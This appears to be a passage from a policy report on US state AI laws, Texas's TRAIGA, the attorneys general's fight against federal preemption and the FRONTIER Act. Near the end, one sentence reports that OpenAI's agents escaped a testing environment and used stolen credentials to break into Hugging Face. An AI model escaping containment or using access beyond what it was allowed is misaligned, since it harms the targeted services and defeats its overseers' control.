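MultiState called the enacted bill a retreat from robust regulation and a victory for industry groups. For private companies, the comparison with HB 1709 supports the first description. The second needs some qualification, because some opponents still objected to the reduced bill. Texas Policy Research had urged legislators to reject it unless they amended it substantially, citing its cost and the growth of the regulatory state, as the group recalled in *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, liked the reduced bill's focus on "real harms", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025).

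Ferraro and Saber counted Texas as the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive AI law, and predicted that TRAIGA would subject many companies to review but few to punishment. A Republican legislature passed this general AI law almost unanimously while Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from enforcing such laws. But the vote is weak evidence of support for stricter rules, since the bill required so little of most companies.

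TRAIGA took effect on January 1, 2026. By early December, there was no public record of an investigation or enforcement action under it, although investigations can remain confidential. The act gave the attorney general until September 1 to open the complaint page, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says the page is live.

There is also no public record of any company entering the sandbox. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reported in the summer of 2026 on a separate government sandbox, created by another law. It said appointments to TRAIGA's advisory council were still pending. But the Department of Information Resources had published a standard notice that agencies can use to disclose their AI systems.

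Attorney General Ken Paxton also pursued technology companies under the state's older consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) reports that this law already let him demand documents and sworn testimony before filing suit. In May he used it to investigate Meta's AI glasses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*. TRAIGA also lets the attorney general demand information, but that power adds less in Texas than it would in a state whose attorney general had no such tool.

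Paxton's largest AI case followed the same pattern. On October 23 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* described the suit as alleging breaches of consumer protection law. The alleged harms resemble those covered by TRAIGA's first ban, but a TRAIGA claim would have required 60 days' notice and proof that OpenAI intended to encourage them. Paxton asked the court to make OpenAI block minors from its product and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. These demands go well beyond anything in HB 1709.

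Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's US Senate campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk's chatbot over sexual deepfakes. Whatever Paxton's motives, a law that only one elected official can enforce depends heavily on that official's priorities.

Those priorities may soon change. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November election for attorney general, and Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reported that he and the incoming governor had promised more industry regulation and consumer protection. According to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*, Representative Suleman Lalani has filed HB 914 for the 2027 session, which would extend the duty to disclose AI from government agencies to businesses. The bill would restore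 one small part of HB 1709's notice to consumers and apply it to any AI system that interacts with them, starting September 1, 2027.

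## The attorneys general's letters and the fight over federal preemption

House Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. According to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), it would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system as any statistical process that issues a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision. That definition would have covered the lender's software in the Colorado example and the algorithms that Nebraska restricts in health insurance.

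States could still have passed AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) pointed out that they would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that before the House voted, the bill's drafters exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. A state could therefore have prosecuted someone for a criminal deepfake, but it probably could not have enforced a civil rule requiring businesses to disclose their use of chatbots.

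DLA Piper found it unclear whether the moratorium would also block states from applying general laws, such as consumer protection statutes, to AI. The question mattered to state attorneys general because they bring many of their technology cases under those statutes.

### The first letter and the Senate vote

On May 16, 2025, 40 attorneys general asked Congress to drop the moratorium, two days after a House committee rejected an attempt to remove it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they called it "irresponsible" to block all state action while Congress failed to act. Their main complaint was that the bill would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

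The attorneys general cited state laws on AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that deceive voters, rent-setting algorithms, spam calls and undisclosed chatbots, as well as privacy laws that let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. Most of these are narrow laws of the kind legislatures kept passing in 2025.

The attorneys general said they would accept a federal framework that states could enforce alongside the federal government. Congress would write a single rule, and a state attorney general could sue a company for breaking it. Federal law on children's online privacy already works this way.

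The House passed the bill six days later, by 215 to 214. In the Senate, the moratorium faced a rule that keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of budget bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to stop enforcing AI laws to receive certain broadband funds. He then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's protection for musicians' voices.

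Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of June 30 and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early the next morning. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the deal had failed. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

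The letter contributed to the defeat of the ban on state AI laws, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The House passed the ban despite the letter. By the time the Senate voted, 17 Republican governors had also objected, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and more than 100 consumer and child advocacy groups. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributed the defeat mainly to conservatives who distrusted large technology companies. One of them, the activist Mike Davis, urged listeners of Steve Bannon's podcast to call their senators and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

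The attorneys general had a direct connection to Senator Blackburn of Tennessee, whose decision mattered most. On June 18, she and Senator Cantwell held a virtual roundtable with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, both of whom had signed the letter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Tennessee's attorney general was a Republican, so the objections were harder to dismiss as a Democratic campaign.

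### The second letter

Republican leaders tried again in November, circulating new preemption language for the annual defence bill, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump now backed the effort openly and asked Congress to put the ban in that bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

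On November 25, 36 attorneys general urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defence bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They repeated most of the arguments in the first letter and added newer worries about chatbots that hold inappropriate conversations with children or feed users' delusions. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* notes that they also wanted narrow AI laws to supplement the older statutes against unfair and deceptive practices, and that they said states could respond to a new technology faster than Congress.

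California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also wrote separately to ask that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules.

Congress left the ban out of the defence bill. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11.

### Who signed

Some reports overstate the number of signatories to the first letter. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) gave it as 49, but it was 40. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the second letter, lists the signatories inconsistently. Its press release names Nevada, but a list of state codes on another of its pages has NE, the code for Nebraska.

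| Signatories | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, including the District of Columbia | 23 | 22 |
| Republicans | 15 | 11 |
| US territories | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 36 |

Every Democratic state attorney general signed the first letter, and so did slightly more than half of the Republicans. Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia signed the first letter but not the second. All of them except Colorado had Republican attorneys general. Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands signed only the second.

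The timing suggests that Trump's public support for the ban kept some Republicans from signing the second letter. But none of the six offices appears to have given a reason, and there are other possible explanations. Virginia's attorney general had lost his bid for re-election three weeks earlier. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, had led the Republican governors against the moratorium. Colorado's attorney general was responsible for enforcing the most ambitious of the laws at risk, so his absence is unlikely to mean he supported preemption. The second letter's four leaders still included two Republicans, the attorneys general of New Hampshire and Utah.

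Texas signed neither letter, but some of its Republicans disagreed with Cruz. Capriglione, TRAIGA's author, told Privacy Daily that he had taken his opposition directly to the state's other senator, John Cornyn, and to Cruz's staff (*State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025). State Senator Angela Paxton wrote to both senators asking them to remove the provision. Governor Abbott's signing statement showed that he was prepared for either outcome.

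### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption were most concerned about the cost of complying with many different laws. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a May 2025 hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company could follow fifty sets of rules. Laurel Lee, a Republican representative from Florida, said that large companies could afford to deal with a patchwork but small, innovative ones could not. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association also wanted predictable standards, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

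They also appealed to the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. A company may train an AI model in one state and use it to serve customers in all of them. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025). Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee, gave the example of a data centre that draws its power from another state.

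The moratorium's supporters had a third concern, that Chinese companies could overtake American developers if state rules slowed the Americans down. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the moratorium would let companies build technology for the military and critical infrastructure without interference from "anti-innovation politicians".

The attorneys general had a good answer to the first argument. The cost of fifty different rules is a reason to have one federal rule, but the moratorium would have left most of the field with no rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium in committee, hoped Congress would replace it with a federal framework within the ten years, but the bill didn't require Congress to do so.

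Their answer to the commerce argument was weaker. Some critics said the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. But Congress often overrides state law in matters of interstate commerce, and the attorneys general, by accepting a federal framework, had largely conceded that it could do so here. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, argued more practically that many industries already operate under different state and local rules.

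The two sides mostly shared the same goal on China, but they lacked evidence about how much state laws slow developers down. Most of the 2025 laws, such as those on using AI to deny insurance claims, seem unlikely to affect a race to build better models.

### From executive order to FRONTIER Act

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, could not override state law by itself, but it told federal agencies to use the powers they already had. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department joined xAI's Colorado lawsuit in April 2026. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and told it to explore withholding broadband money from the states that had them. The Commerce Department missed the deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation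 Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. The theory is that a law against algorithmic discrimination could force a model to give a less accurate answer, which would deceive consumers. The FTC proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026. By then, Colorado had voted to repeal the duty of care that best fitted the theory. A policy statement does not bind the courts, which would decide for themselves whether a conflict exists.

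Only Congress could settle the matter, and on March 20 the White House sent it a legislative framework. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* reported that the framework would override state laws on developers' liability and avoid creating a new regulator. The White House wanted a law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer (2026). Blackburn, who had done more than anyone to defeat the moratorium, released her own 291-page draft of a national law at about the same time. A federal law with its own protections was consistent with her objection in 2025 that states were protecting people while Congress did nothing.

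In June, the White House and members of Congress discussed a deal that would combine preemption of some state AI laws with support for child safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a draft bill that month that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

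Their draft was much narrower than the moratorium. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that it would override laws specifically regulating model development, such as a California law on disclosing training data. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could also displace three state laws on frontier developers. Most of the narrow 2025 laws outside California and New York would probably have survived, because they govern the use of AI rather than its development.

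In July, the two representatives introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. Capitol Releases noted that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption again after seven weeks of comments, and that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill. ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, still objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

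The attorneys general changed their approach as well. In 2025 they had mainly asked Congress not to interfere, but 26 of them asked it in September 2026 to regulate the industry immediately. They were reacting to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models. According to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, they wanted federal oversight of safety testing and government-led investigations with public findings. They also insisted that states keep their ability to oversee the industry. Their terms for a federal law had changed little since 2025.

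Trahan came closer to those terms in November, when she proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Federal law would then set a minimum standard, as Bonta had asked, but developers would not get the uniform rules promised in the FRONTIER Act.

Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws by early December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Preemption remains possible, since Trahan is a Democrat, but their victory makes a ban without federal protections much less likely. EPIC has contested every federal move since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

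### Whether the threat deterred states

Legislators kept filing bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) counted 1,561 by March, 29% more than the firm's total for all of 2025. NCSL's tracker had passed 800 by March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), a post critical of the trend. NCSL had counted about 550 by mid-May 2025.

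Legislators risk little politically by filing a bill, however, so a federal threat is more likely to affect which bills become law than which are filed. By mid-2026, 29 states had enacted AI legislation, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws but had not dramatically reduced the number of laws.

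That drop is partly due to the legislative calendar. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota do not hold regular sessions in even-numbered years. At least three of them passed AI laws in 2025, so about a third of the ten-state decline would probably have happened without any threat from Washington.

Individual states offer better evidence of deterrence. MultiState reported that the threat to broadband money led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation. Virginia had been a likely place for a broad bill to return because a Democrat had replaced Governor Youngkin, who vetoed the 2025 bill. The threat evidently influenced legislators even though the Commerce Department had not yet said which laws would put the money at risk.

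The White House directly pressured its Republican allies in Florida and Utah. In Utah, it opposed the AI Transparency Act, a bill on frontier developers sponsored by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill did not become law. Most state bills fail anyway, but presidents rarely oppose one sponsored by a member of their own party.

Other states went ahead with AI legislation. Connecticut, where a broad bill had died in 2025, passed an AI act in 2026. Oregon and Washington passed bills on companion chatbots. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) found that the year's new laws included duties to audit and report, and affirmative duties to prevent discrimination, the kind of duty that had stalled in 2025.

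Legislators also favoured narrower subjects, such as chatbots, health care and algorithmic pricing, over general AI bills, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. That preference was already clear in 2025, before Trump signed the executive order, so the order cannot be its main cause.

Illinois went furthest, enacting a law on frontier models in July that requires independent audits. California's 2025 law makes large developers explain how they will limit catastrophic risks, but it does not require an outside auditor to check. Illinois added this substantial duty seven months after the executive order, in the part of AI policy where Congress was closest to preempting the states. The FRONTIER Act would set a national standard for the same subjects, including audits, so if it passed with its preemption clause intact, the Illinois law would be among the first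 preempted.
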